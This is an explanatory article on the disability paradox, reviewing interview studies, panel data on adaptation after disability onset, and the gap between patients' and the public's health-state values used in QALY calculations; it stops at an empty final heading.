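# Disabled people's well-being: the disability paradox and what the evidence shows

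## What the disability paradox is and how it was found

The disability paradox is the gap between the quality of life that disabled people report and the lower quality that others expect. Many people with serious, lasting disabilities say their lives are good, but the general public and many health workers assume otherwise. Researchers measured this gap well before anyone named it. In a 1978 study that the encyclopedia entry *Disability and Well-Being* calls a classic, dialysis patients rated their own quality of life at 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the general public rated life on dialysis at 0.32.

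Whether disabled people's lives are good is a separate question from whether their lives are as good as they would have been without the disability. A life can be good and still be less good than it would have been otherwise. The dialysis figures show that patients and the public disagree, but they don't show how the same patients would have rated their lives with working kidneys.

### Well-being, ratings and two views of disability

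Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Hedonists hold that it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

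Suppose that someone loses the use of her legs and a few years later is as cheerful as before. A hedonist would say she has suffered no lasting loss of well-being. A desire theorist would say it depends on whether she still wants to run. An objective-list theorist may say that the loss of physical achievement makes her life worse in one respect even if she never misses it, though other goods may have made up for the loss.

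Surveys measure well-being indirectly, by asking people to rate their happiness, health, quality of life or life satisfaction (how satisfied they are with their life as a whole). *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (Hiller, 2023), a philosopher's review of the research, treats these as distinct concepts, although the findings mostly point the same way whichever one a study uses. Ratings also depend on how people use the scale. For example, *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* notes that respondents tend to rate their health against that of people about their own age, but adds that differences in how people use the scale cannot be the main cause of the gap. Ratings are therefore evidence about well-being, and sometimes good evidence, but a person could be mistaken about how well their life is going. On an objective-list theory, this could be true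 even of someone who is content.

Philosophers discussing the second question, about comparison, have largely taken their terms from Elizabeth Barnes's book *The Minority Body* (2016). In the passage that Hiller quotes, a bad-difference view holds that having a disability is bad for a person and "would still be a bad thing even if society was fully accommodating". A mere-difference view denies this, holding that disability makes a person "physically non-standard" but does not "(by itself or automatically) make you worse off".

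The condition of a fully accommodating society matters because a defender of the mere-difference view can grant that disabled people fare worse at present, as long as the cause is ableism (prejudice against disabled people and unjust failure to accommodate them). Those who hold the bad-difference view can likewise accept that most disabled people live well, and that some live better than they did before they became disabled. An average well-being rating, whether low or high, therefore does not settle the dispute by itself. Barnes, whose argument rests largely on disabled people's testimony, limits it to physical disabilities.

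### Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews

The term "disability paradox" comes from *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999), but others had noticed in the 1980s that some severely disabled people rated their quality of life as high or extremely high. *Chronic Illness as a Source of Happiness* (Hoppe, 2013) credits a researcher named Freedman with describing this first. Albrecht and Devlieger wanted to explain the pattern from disabled people's own accounts. They held semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people, using prepared questions but letting people answer at length. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% reported an excellent or good quality of life.

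That figure is approximate, despite its decimal place. Even a random sample of 153 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and the figure covers only people with moderate or serious disabilities. The interviews also recorded only disabled people's views of their own lives, so Albrecht and Devlieger relied on earlier research into public attitudes for evidence of observers' low expectations.

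Albrecht and Devlieger's explanation is that quality of life depends on a balance of body, mind and spirit within the person and on harmonious relations with other people and the surroundings. They found this both among people who called their lives good and among those who called them poor. "Body" here means physical function, and "mind" means rational and intellectual capacities. Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, describe "spirit" as a sense of belonging to a higher order, or of having a purpose beyond oneself. Because the body is one element among several, a person can reach a balance that includes an impaired body.

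The people who reported a poor life described pain, fatigue, loss of control, and the loneliness of living with them. Those who reported a good life described having control over their bodies, minds and lives. This difference matters because pain and exhaustion do not closely match the visible severity of a disability, and someone who walks unaided may have more of both than a wheelchair user.

Mavaddat and colleagues interviewed 28 stroke survivors in England four to six months after the stroke and found something similar. Eight had significant physical disability but called their health good or excellent. They set themselves small goals and felt in charge of their recovery, and most had relatives and therapists who encouraged them. Seven others had minimal disability but called their health fair or poor. They talked about tiredness, pain, fear of another stroke, and the jobs or family roles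 they had lost.

This partly supports Albrecht and Devlieger. The researchers sorted what they heard under the headings of body, mind, spirit and environment, so we should expect those headings to fit. They also left out people with severe speech or cognitive problems. Such a small number of interviews cannot show whether optimism raises people's ratings of their health or whether feeling healthier makes people optimistic.

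Pols and Limburg (2015) make a sharper challenge in *A Matter of Taste?*. They think talk of balance misdescribes what people do when they answer such questions. They studied people in the Netherlands with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease of the motor nerves that gradually takes away movement and kills half of patients within three years of diagnosis. They interviewed 11 patients who were expecting or living with a feeding tube, and drew on a colleague's observations and interviews with 28 more.

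When asked about their quality of life, these patients looked for things they still enjoyed or valued. Mrs Ralphs, who could no longer get out of bed, mentioned her clear mind and the birthday party her children had given her. She did not weigh these against her losses. According to Pols and Limburg, her condition had become the starting point for everything else. Another patient, Piet, had once said that he would not want to go on living if he needed a feeding tube. But he recalled that he had never wanted a wheelchair either, and now he asked his wife to push him so that they could go out together.

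On this account, pain, nausea and fatigue take away the ability to have pleasures, rather than being weighed against them.

Part of this criticism seems misdirected, because Albrecht and Devlieger's balance, as they summarise it, is a harmony among the parts of a life and doesn't require subtracting bad things from good ones. The observation about how people answer still matters. If people rate their lives by the good things in them, without comparing them to a life without the impairment, a high rating is decent evidence that the life is good but rather weak evidence about what the person has lost through disability. It is uncertain how far this holds outside a small group with a rapidly fatal disease, since someone who lost a leg last year can hardly avoid the comparison, while someone deaf from birth has no earlier hearing life to compare with.

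### The comparison with non-disabled people

Summaries of the 1999 study often report only the 54.3% figure. In a passage quoted in *Disability and Well-Being*, Albrecht and Devlieger compared this figure with the 80–85% of people without disabilities who say they are satisfied or very satisfied. On the face of it, the study that named the paradox also indicates that disabled people report good lives considerably less often than others do.

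The difference between the two percentages, 26 to 31 points, does not measure the harm that disability does, because the percentages are based on different questions. The first is the share of people who called their quality of life good or excellent. The second is the share who were satisfied, and a person can be satisfied with a life whose quality he or she would call only fair. All 153 interviewees were disabled, so the second figure must also come from other research, with other respondents.

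A 1990 American survey by Mehnert and colleagues, reported by Hiller, allows a cleaner comparison because it measured life satisfaction in both groups. Over two-thirds of disabled respondents said they were satisfied with their lives, but disabled respondents were also more than four times as likely as non-disabled people to say they were dissatisfied. The share who were very or somewhat satisfied fell from 86% among people with slight disabilities to 49% among those with very severe ones.

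This comparison is only a rough guide to how disabled people's lives would have gone without their disabilities, because the non-disabled respondents may also differ from them in age, income and much else. Panel studies, which question the same people before and after a disability begins, give a better guide. The 1999 interviews establish that a good life with a serious disability is common. They don't support the claim that disability makes no difference, and Albrecht and Devlieger's own comparison is mild evidence against it.

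### Whether there is a paradox at all

The disability paradox is not a paradox in the strict sense, which requires statements that cannot all be true. Disabled people rate their lives higher than observers predict, and non-disabled people rate their own lives higher still. These findings are compatible, and the gap between disabled people's ratings and observers' predictions is puzzling only to people who expected the two to match. *Disability and Well-Being* accordingly calls this gap just a notable piece of data.

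Hoppe, an anthropologist who interviewed people with multiple sclerosis in Dublin and Amsterdam, thinks the name "disability paradox" does some harm. Anyone who calls the reports paradoxical assumes that health is the main thing that decides how good a life is, and so adopts the observer's view before the inquiry starts. Hoppe describes being drawn to that assumption when interviewing Sarah, a former doctor who spent most of the day in bed and depended on eight carers. Sarah complained about carers who left her telephone out of reach and about people who stared, but she said that overall she led a good life. Hoppe left the interview feeling sorry for her and doubting that she was as happy as she said.

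Koch (2000) had already made a related objection in *The illusion of paradox*, a reply to Albrecht and Devlieger. As summarised in *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, Koch's view was that social support, money, personal outlook and ways of coping could explain the pattern. Koch (2005) later explained in *Quality of Life and the Problem with QALY Researchers* that quality of life depends on education, work, family, income, expectations and, for disabled people, on such things as dropped kerbs, transport and financial help. Because all this varies, a medical description of someone's body predicts little about their quality of life, and observers who rely on that description alone are guessing.

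Koch is closer to Albrecht and Devlieger than the title of the reply suggests, since they also give weight to a person's social setting and surroundings. The gap between disabled people's reports and observers' judgments remains under Koch's objection, but the question becomes why observers leave so much out rather than why disabled people say what they say. The objection also makes it hard to draw a quick moral. If a good life with a disability depends on money and help, one reader will conclude that society does the damage when it withholds them, and another that disability is a disadvantage which money and help can offset.

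In *Explaining the disability paradox* (2012), Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues examined the idea using the 2007 Swiss Health Survey, a telephone survey of 18,760 people aged 15 or over. They built one index of impairments, such as poor sight or hearing, incontinence and lack of energy, and another of limitations in everyday activities, such as walking, dressing, shopping or using public transport. They also included pain, personal and social circumstances, and each person's rating of their own health, for 20 variables in all.

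Their method draws a line between two variables only if the two remain associated once all the others are known. Where there is no line between impairment $I$ and perceived health $H$, the model treats them as conditionally independent given the remaining variables $Z$:

$$P(H \mid I, Z) = P(H \mid Z)$$

If a person's circumstances and limitations are already known, also knowing about the impairment doesn't help predict how healthy that person feels. The researchers estimated the links between variables by repeatedly predicting each variable from all the others on subsamples of the data. They kept the links that recurred often enough to limit the expected number of false links to at most five.

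Fellinghauer and colleagues found that only limitations in activity, not impairment itself, were directly connected to how healthy people felt. Impairment was connected to those limitations only through circumstances such as social support, marriage, age and paid work. The researchers conclude that the paradox seems to disappear once circumstances are taken into account, because an impairment makes people feel unhealthy when it stops them from doing things, and whether it does depends on their situation.

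The result fits Koch's view well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey measured perceived health, not life satisfaction or well-being, and many people who feel unhealthy are still happy with their lives. Most of the impairments were mild (over 70% of the sample had at least one), unlike the serious disabilities in the 1999 interviews. A missing line may also mean that a link exists but was too unstable for the method to keep.

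The larger difficulty is that the Swiss survey questioned everyone only once, so it cannot show which variable changed which. If someone loses a job because of an impairment, and losing the job then narrows what that person can do, the graph will show the whole effect passing through paid work, with no direct line from the impairment, although the impairment started it. The same pattern would appear whether employers refused to hire disabled people who could do the work or the impairment itself made the work impossible, which are very different cases on a mere-difference view.

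## How life satisfaction changes after a disability begins

One possible reason people with serious disabilities report good lives is that they get used to their condition. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, a partial or full return of happiness or life satisfaction to its earlier level after circumstances change. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, point out that researchers use the term both for the return itself and for the quite different processes behind it. Someone may stop noticing a discomfort, notice it but mind it less, take up new interests, or move somewhere that makes daily life easier. Yearly survey ratings can show a return, but rarely which of these processes produced it.

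### The 1978 study of accident victims

Popular accounts of adaptation usually go back to a 1978 paper in which Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared lottery winners with people who had spinal cord injuries. Hiller, like Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, points out that the paper did not report that both groups returned to their previous happiness, although Gilbert says they did in the blog post *Adaptation to disability*.

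The 29 injured people rated their present happiness at 2.96 on a scale up to 5, and their happiness before the accident at 4.41. A comparison group of people who had neither won a lottery nor had such an accident rated their present happiness at 3.82. The gap between the two groups was more than three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's ratings spread), so the average member of the comparison group was happier than about 78% of the injured people. Brickman and his co-authors were surprised that the injured people still rated their present happiness above the midpoint of the scale, though this rating was well below the one they gave for their happiness before the accident.

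The study could not have shown a return to the old level, because the researchers questioned each person only once, within about a year of the injury. The 4.41 for past happiness also relies on memory, and people who have recently lost the use of their legs may remember their earlier lives as happier than they were. The true fall could therefore be smaller than the 1.45 points between the two ratings.

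Later research on spinal cord injury also found a gap in well-being. Schulz and Decker (1985) studied people aged 40 and over with spinal cord injuries, who scored an average of 10.76 out of 18 on a life-satisfaction index, compared with 13.2 in a general population sample. Hiller describes this study as the best evidence in an influential review of adaptation. Dijkers (1997) pooled the studies then available and concluded that people with spinal cord injuries have, on average, a lower quality of life than people without them.

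### Why panel studies give a better comparison

These studies compare injured people with other people, who may have differed from them all along. Oswald and Powdthavee used the British Household Panel Survey, which followed the same people from year to year, and had five consecutive years of ratings for 61 people who became disabled. In the two years before the disability began, these people's life satisfaction averaged about 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with nearly 5.3 for non-disabled people. A researcher who surveyed them only afterwards would have attributed that half-point difference to the disability as well.

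A panel study avoids much of this error. Interviewers ask a large sample the same question every year, starting before anyone knows who will become disabled. When someone reports a disability, researchers compare that person's later ratings with their earlier ones, and subtract the changes with age and from year to year seen in people who stay non-disabled. Another advantage is that nobody joins a general household survey to talk about adjusting to a disability. Gilbert notes that studies which recruit disabled people for that purpose may attract the more outgoing ones.

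In symbols, the life satisfaction $LS$ of person $i$ in year $t$ is

$$LS_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta X_{it} + \sum_k \delta_k A_{kit} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ stands for everything about the person that stays the same, such as a cheerful temperament, and $\gamma_t$ for whatever affects everyone in a given year. $X_{it}$ covers measured circumstances that change, such as marriage, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. $A_{kit}$ equals 1 if the person is $k$ years from the start of a disability and 0 otherwise, so $\delta_0$ is the change in the first year and $\delta_5$ is the change that remains five years after the start. If $\delta_5$ is closer to zero than $\delta_0$, people have partly adapted, and if $\delta_5$ is zero, their life satisfaction has fully recovered.

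The method still cannot separate the effect of a disability from the effects of unmeasured events that happen at the same time. The baseline is also uncertain when health declines slowly, because people may already be less satisfied by the time they first report a disability. A baseline taken during that decline makes the fall in satisfaction look smaller and the recovery more complete.

### How far people recover

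The psychologist Richard Lucas published the first large panel study of the question in 2007. In a German panel of 39,987 people, 679 acquired a disability, and Lucas followed them for about seven years before and seven years after it began. A British panel of 27,406 people added 272 more, with shorter records. Life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, with the largest falls among people with severe disabilities and only a very small one among Germans with mild disabilities. Lucas found little sign of recovery in the following years. Changes in income and employment explained only a small part of the fall. Hiller reports that disabled people were still half a standard deviation below their earlier level after Lucas allowed for these changes.

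Oswald and Powdthavee used data from the same British panel and found that life satisfaction partly recovered. They counted people as disabled only if they were too ill or disabled to work. They called the disability severe if the person could not do at least one of housework, climbing stairs, dressing, and walking for ten minutes. Among the 61 people with five years of ratings, average satisfaction fell from 4.8 to 3.7 in the year the disability began and had risen to 4.1 two years later.

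The main estimates compare the effect of disability in its first year with the effect on someone who was also disabled for the three previous years. They come from two statistical models, which give different results.

| Model and severity | Effect in first year (points on the 1–7 scale) | Effect after three further years | Share of the fall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects, moderate | −0.63 | −0.77 | none |
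| Random effects, severe | −0.96 | −1.06 | none |
| Fixed effects, moderate | −0.41 | −0.20 | about 50% |
| Fixed effects, severe | −0.60 | −0.41 | just over 30% |

The last column gives the share of the initial fall that later disappears. Gilbert is wrong to say it means that people return to 50% or 30% of their previous happiness.

A fixed-effects model uses only changes within each person's life. A random-effects model also uses differences between people, and assumes that a person's usual level of satisfaction is unrelated to whether they are disabled. If people who stay disabled for many years tended to be less satisfied from the start, a random-effects model would count part of that earlier dissatisfaction as an effect of the length of the disability, which could hide a real recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee think this probably explains their disagreement with Lucas, whose methods were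 closer to random effects, but they say they cannot be certain.

The fixed-effects model seems the better choice, since people in the British data who became disabled were less satisfied beforehand. But its results are not very stable. When Oswald and Powdthavee limited the analysis to people who had answered in every year, the estimated recovery from severe disability rose from just over 30% to more than 60%.

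The choice of model cannot be the whole explanation, because Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues (2018), in *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being*, also used fixed effects and found no recovery. They analysed thirteen years of data from an Australian panel of about 12,600 working-age people, and counted a disability if it limited the work a person could do. Among those who kept reporting the disability at every later interview, life satisfaction fell by about 0.9 points on a 0–10 scale and stayed down for ten years.

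In the same Australian panel, people who reported a disability in only one year were less satisfied that year and then recovered. Those with a long-lasting disability that was not severe were clearly less satisfied only in the first year, while those with a long-lasting severe disability had a drop in satisfaction of about 0.6 points that did not shrink. Jones and colleagues suggest that worsening health may conceal adaptation, since a person can get used to one limitation while acquiring another. They also judged severity by what people reported after the disability began, so anyone who found a way to keep working was more likely to be placed in the less severe group.

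The same Australians also rated separate parts of their lives. Satisfaction with health fell by 2.5 points and stayed low, but satisfaction with money recovered by the ninth year, and satisfaction with free time rose at first. Lasting dissatisfaction with income therefore cannot by itself explain lasting dissatisfaction with life as a whole.

Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez's two studies of the German panel, published in 2010 and 2012, are among the more optimistic. Five years after a disability began, men's life satisfaction was not significantly different from its level three years before onset. Hiller objects that 63% of the people in the 2012 sample counted as disabled only because they had reported poor health two years running, and that they stayed in the sample even if they later got better. Their satisfaction may have returned because they recovered from an illness rather than because they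 adapted to a disability. The Australian results for one-year disabilities support this objection, although Jones and colleagues were also puzzled to find that people who were disabled at the outset and later ceased to be were no more satisfied with life overall.

Like Pagán-Rodríguez, *Can time heal all wounds?* (2019) found full recovery. It followed about 5,000 older Europeans who developed difficulties with everyday activities, and their life satisfaction returned to its earlier level. Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, studied more than 9,000 people in Britain who reported the start of a long-standing illness or disability. Their ratings of both life and health fell sharply and then partly recovered, with life satisfaction recovering more than health. If these people had simply been getting better, one would expect their health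 ratings to recover at least as much. So at least some of the recovery in life satisfaction is probably due to adaptation or a change in the standards people use when they answer.

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted as disabled. They found the fullest recoveries when they used broad definitions that included milder or temporary conditions, and the most lasting losses among people with severe and permanent disabilities. Poole (2022), in a doctoral thesis on British panel data, likewise found that severity influenced the change in well-being more than anything else. Oswald and Powdthavee's results fit this pattern less well, because they found some recovery even among people who could neither work nor manage all basic daily tasks.

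These figures are averages, and people vary widely around them. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) used personality tests that 307 people had taken before they became disabled. After four years of disability, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied with life than moderately disagreeable ones.

The more recent *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* also found varied paths among 3,724 Australians, who were followed for up to ten years after reporting a disability in 2011. About 33% kept a high health-related quality of life and 36.5% a low one, while 18.9% improved from a middling level and 11.6% declined. Many were already disabled when the study began, so their quality of life before disability is unknown and the study can't show whether they returned to it. The measure also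 includes physical functioning and pain, so some impairments lower the score by definition, however content the person is.

### A lower rating can still be a good one

People can become less satisfied with their lives after a disability begins and still be fairly satisfied. In the Australian panel, people with a work-limiting disability rated their lives at 7.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.9 for everyone else.

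Life satisfaction is lower among people with the most serious disabilities. In Mehnert and colleagues' American survey, only 61% of people with somewhat severe disabilities were satisfied with their lives, as were fewer than half of those with very severe ones. Powdthavee (2009) found that British people who had been seriously disabled for four years or more rated their lives 4.16 on average on the scale from 1 to 7. Hiller takes this as a sign that even severely disabled people's lives are satisfactory on average, since 4 is the midpoint. But the average is only slightly above the midpoint, so many people must have rated their lives below it.

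On these figures, most people with a disability have a good life, but this is much less common among those with more severe disabilities. Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews could not show whether people who reported good lives had been more satisfied before their disability began, and the panel studies suggest that many of them had.

### Disability from birth

Panel studies can compare people's life satisfaction before and after a disability begins, but not for people born with one. Researchers can only compare them with other people, and as adults they are often at least as satisfied. Hiller cites two studies in which adults with spina bifida, a condition in which the spine does not form properly before birth, were as satisfied with their lives as other adults. Hergenröder and Blank (2009) found the same for adults with cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement caused by early damage to the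 brain. In an American study by Kinney and Coyle (1992), people with disabilities from birth had a mean life satisfaction of 5.30, compared with 4.97 for those who had acquired theirs.

One explanation is that people born with a disability build their plans and tastes around the body they have, whereas someone who loses the ability to run at forty may have organised much of their life around running. Hiller favours this explanation, but others also fit the evidence.

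Children with cerebral palsy report a lower quality of life than their peers, according to a 2021 review by Makris and colleagues, and other studies suggest that pain and poor sleep are causes. The better results for adults may mean that people come to terms with the condition as they grow up. They may also reflect who was surveyed, because the children and adults in these studies are different people. Those with the most severe cerebral palsy tend to die younger, so the adults surveyed may always have had milder conditions.

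Jamoom, Horner-Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Age at disability onset and self-reported health status*, compared 11,905 disabled American adults by the age at which their disability began. They asked about health rather than life satisfaction. About 25% of those disabled by age 21 called their health fair or poor, compared with 41% of those disabled between 22 and 44 and more than half of those disabled later. After the researchers allowed for current age, education, work and other differences, the odds of reporting fair or poor health were still at least 1.5 times as high in the later groups as among those disabled by 21.

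This could be because people disabled early adjust better, but Jamoom and colleagues mention a simpler possibility. Disabilities that begin in later life often come from conditions such as arthritis and diabetes, which make people feel ill, whereas a person with cerebral palsy may have trouble walking but be otherwise healthy. The age at which a disability begins therefore partly reflects the kind of disability.

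### How much of the gap is social

Emerson and colleagues (2020), whose work Hiller reviews, found lower well-being among disabled people in Britain and calculated that social and economic differences accounted for 73% of the gap. The calculation compares the gap before and after a statistical adjustment:

$$\text{share accounted for} = \frac{\text{raw gap} - \text{adjusted gap}}{\text{raw gap}}$$

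Suppose disabled people score 10 points lower than others, but only 2.7 points lower than non-disabled people in similar social and economic circumstances. Those circumstances then account for 73% of the gap. The share depends partly on what researchers measure. In an earlier study of Australians aged 15 to 29, Emerson and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment, which accounted for 74% of the gap in rates of low psychological health but only 54% of the gap in average mental-health scores.

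Van Campen and van Santvoort (2013) found lower life satisfaction and emotional well-being among disabled people than among non-disabled people in all 21 European countries they examined. Low vitality (a lack of energy) explained more of the difference in emotional well-being than any other factor they tested, and much more than work or social contacts. However, they counted people as disabled if illness hampered their daily activities, and people who are ill usually lack energy. They also surveyed people only once, so their sample mixes newly disabled people with those who have had years to adjust.

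As with the Swiss survey, lost work can result from either ableism or impairment, so the 73% and the other 27% can't be read as the parts of the gap due to each. A wheelchair user may be out of work because the only suitable office has steps and the employer won't install a ramp, which is an injustice. Someone with chronic migraine may be out of work mostly because of the impairment, if no employer could plan around attacks that take away several days a week without warning. A survey would count both people as unemployed, and the adjustment puts both losses into the social share. Many cases are mixed, for instance when a worker could manage three days a week and the employer insists on five.

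Some of the 73% may not be an effect of disability. People who are poor or out of work are more likely to become disabled, and their well-being would probably have been below average even without the disability. A survey taken at one time cannot separate poverty that came before a disability from poverty that followed it.

The remaining 27% includes everything the survey left out, such as strangers who stare, doctors who don't listen and buses that a person cannot board, as well as pain and broken sleep, so it doesn't measure the body's effects either. Low vitality is just as hard to classify, because exhaustion can come from multiple sclerosis itself or from an hour's detour to find a station with a lift.

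Comparisons between countries come somewhat closer to isolating social causes, because the same impairments occur everywhere while support varies. In van Campen and van Santvoort's data, the gap in emotional well-being was smallest in Finland, and Hiller notes that it was generally smaller in richer countries with more generous support. This is good evidence that social conditions make a large difference. But even in Finland, disabled people were about half a standard deviation below the average. No country accommodates disabled people fully, so these comparisons cannot show how much of that difference would remain if one did.

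## Why patients and the public rate the same condition differently

In life-satisfaction surveys, people rate their own lives. To compare a longer life with a healthier one, health economists use health-state values, which rate the quality of life in a given condition on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Patients and the general public often value the same condition differently, so health agencies have to decide whose values to use.

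### How researchers obtain a health-state value

The most common method is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living for a fixed time in a certain condition, and then offers a shorter life in full health. The interviewer changes the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If $t$ is the number of years in the condition and $x$ the equally good number of years in full health, the value is

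$$V = \frac{x}{t}$$

Someone who considers ten years on dialysis as good as 5.2 healthy years gives dialysis a value of 0.52. In effect, they would give up 4.8 years of life to be healthy.

Two other methods are widely used. The standard gamble measures the risk of death a person would accept for a chance of full health. People who dislike risk may refuse the gamble even when a condition is bad, which pushes the value they give it towards 1. On the visual analogue scale, the person marks a point on a line between the worst and best health states.

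The 1978 dialysis figures come from *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public*, by Sackett and Torrance, who gave a random sample of the public written descriptions of various conditions. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) reports the figures as 0.56 for patients and 0.39 for the public, while *Disability and Well-Being* gives 0.52 and 0.32. Both pairs could be right, because Sackett and Torrance found that values varied with how long a condition lasted, and the two accounts may have used different durations. Patients rated dialysis higher than the public did in both pairs, by 0.17 in the first and 0.20 in the second.

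### What the gap means for health spending

Agencies calculate quality-adjusted life years, which are in effect healthy years, by multiplying a health-state value by a number of years. Suppose a treatment gives someone on dialysis ten more years of life, still on dialysis. The treatment gains 5.2 healthy years using the patients' value of 0.52, but 3.2 using the public's value of 0.32. Prolonging a patient's life therefore counts as more worthwhile when agencies use patients' values.

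Now suppose a cure gives full health to someone who would otherwise spend those ten years on dialysis. It gains $(1 - 0.52) \times 10 = 4.8$ healthy years using the patients' value and 6.8 using the public's. The patients' higher value therefore increases the estimated benefit of keeping patients alive but reduces the estimated benefit of curing them.

An agency cannot avoid this by using whichever value gives each treatment the larger benefit. If it counted 5.2 healthy years for keeping the patient alive and 6.8 for the cure, it would credit the two treatments together with 12 healthy years in a ten-year period.

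In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, uses the public's judgments of how bad different conditions are. According to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, patients describe their own condition in a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A formula based on the public's judgments then turns their answers into a value. Agencies in Canada, France, the Netherlands and Spain use the same questionnaire with values from their own populations.

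NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt a new set of public values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), by the ABPI, a drug-industry trade body. The new values reflect less willingness among the public to give up years of life to avoid poor health, although some of the change comes from a revised questionnaire and better methods. When researchers applied the new values to a sample of past decisions, cancer medicines became more cost-effective, but for medicines that do not affect how long people live, the cost of each healthy year gained rose by an average of 59%, which NICE calls substantial. That cost rose because, as in the dialysis calculation, a higher value for life in poor health leaves less for a treatment to improve.

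The usual argument for using the public's ratings of health conditions is that the public pays for health care and anyone may come to need it. That is a good reason to let the public decide how much to spend on health, but a weaker reason to rely on its guesses about what a condition is like. How much weaker depends on how far the public's ratings differ from patients' ratings, and why.

### How large the gap is

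The dialysis gap is larger than most. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) pooled earlier research in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* and found no reliable gap. Peeters (2011) pooled 30 studies in a doctoral thesis, *Mind the gap*, and found a small one. Patients' values were higher than the public's by 0.05 with the time trade-off and by 0.04 with the visual analogue scale, but did not differ significantly with the standard gamble.

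The average of 0.05 combines two kinds of studies with different results. In most studies, patients and non-patients both valued a written description of a condition, and their time trade-off values differed by 0.02. In the three comparisons where patients valued their own health, the gap was 0.24. Three comparisons are too few for a precise estimate, but the disability paradox concerns people's own lives, so 0.24 is more relevant to it than the overall average.

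Patients sometimes rate a condition as worse than the public does. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that pain patients gave pain a lower value than non-patients did. They had predicted this, reasoning that outsiders would underestimate pain because it has no clear outward sign. The finding fits Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews, in which people who reported a poor quality of life often described pain and fatigue. It also counts against the idea that ill people rate everything generously.

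### The focusing illusion

The focusing illusion is the tendency to overrate the importance of whatever one is asked to think about. Someone asked to imagine losing an arm will think much more about tasks that need two hands than about the friends, books and meals that would stay the same.

Peeters looked for this illusion by asking people with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that causes painful and swollen joints, what had been important to them in the past week. Members of the public answered the same question as if they had the disease. The public tended to name parts of life that arthritis harms, while the patients named both good and bad things, including symptoms and things unrelated to their illness.

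The focusing illusion would produce this, but so could a failure to foresee adaptation. Peeters gives the example of someone who says that arthritis would stop them playing football. That person may have forgotten the rest of life, or may have considered all of it without foreseeing that watching football could become a pleasure instead. Ubel and colleagues had earlier tried to correct the focusing illusion with exercises that directed people's attention to the rest of life, but the exercises did not reduce the gap.

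### Failure to foresee adaptation

To test whether healthy people foresee adaptation, Riis and colleagues recorded participants' moods during ordinary days. They matched 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. The patients had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average. Most needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, for about three hours each time.

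Every participant carried a handheld computer for a week. Most participants' computers beeped at a random moment in each 90-minute period of the day, and they rated how they had felt just before the beep on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times, so the result did not depend on how well they remembered the week. At the end, they also estimated their average mood in various real and imagined circumstances.

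| Average mood (−2 to 2) | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Same week, from memory | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Typical week, estimated at the end | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people predicted that on dialysis their average mood would be bad, about one point lower than in their typical week. The recorded moods of dialysis patients and healthy people differed by only 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. The study was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size, so dialysis may lower mood a little, but healthy people still greatly overestimated the drop.

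The recordings also give some evidence that patients don't exaggerate their happiness, because their memories of the week matched the moods they had recorded. Healthy people remembered their week as worse than it had been, so they may underrate other people's moods too. But they misremembered their own mood by about 0.2 points, while their forecast differed from the patients' actual mood by more than a full point.

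These patients may have adapted less fully than the results suggest. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part. Those who declined reported a similar average mood on a questionnaire, but some were too tired to fill it in. The researchers also had no record of anyone's mood before the illness. The panel studies, which had measurements from before the disability, usually found at most a partial recovery after a severe disability. Riis and colleagues found no significant difference in life satisfaction either, but with 49 pairs they could easily have missed a loss of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Oswald and Powdthavee found a loss of about that size after several years of severe disability.

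Kidney failure still burdens patients, even though the public misjudges what living with it is like. Churchill, Morgan and Torrance (1984) found that hospital dialysis patients gave their own health an average value of 0.57, compared with 0.80 among kidney transplant recipients. A value of 0.57 means that a patient would give up more than four of every ten remaining years of life to be well. Patients can be in a good mood most of the day and still want to be free of the strict diet and the hours at the clinic.

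Patients know more than the public about life on dialysis, but they too can misjudge life without it and may have forgotten what it is like. Patients in the mood study thought their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, but healthy people actually averaged 0.83. In a time trade-off, patients compare their lives with full health, so they will give up too many years if they overrate how happy healthy people are.

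### Different readings of the scale and response shift

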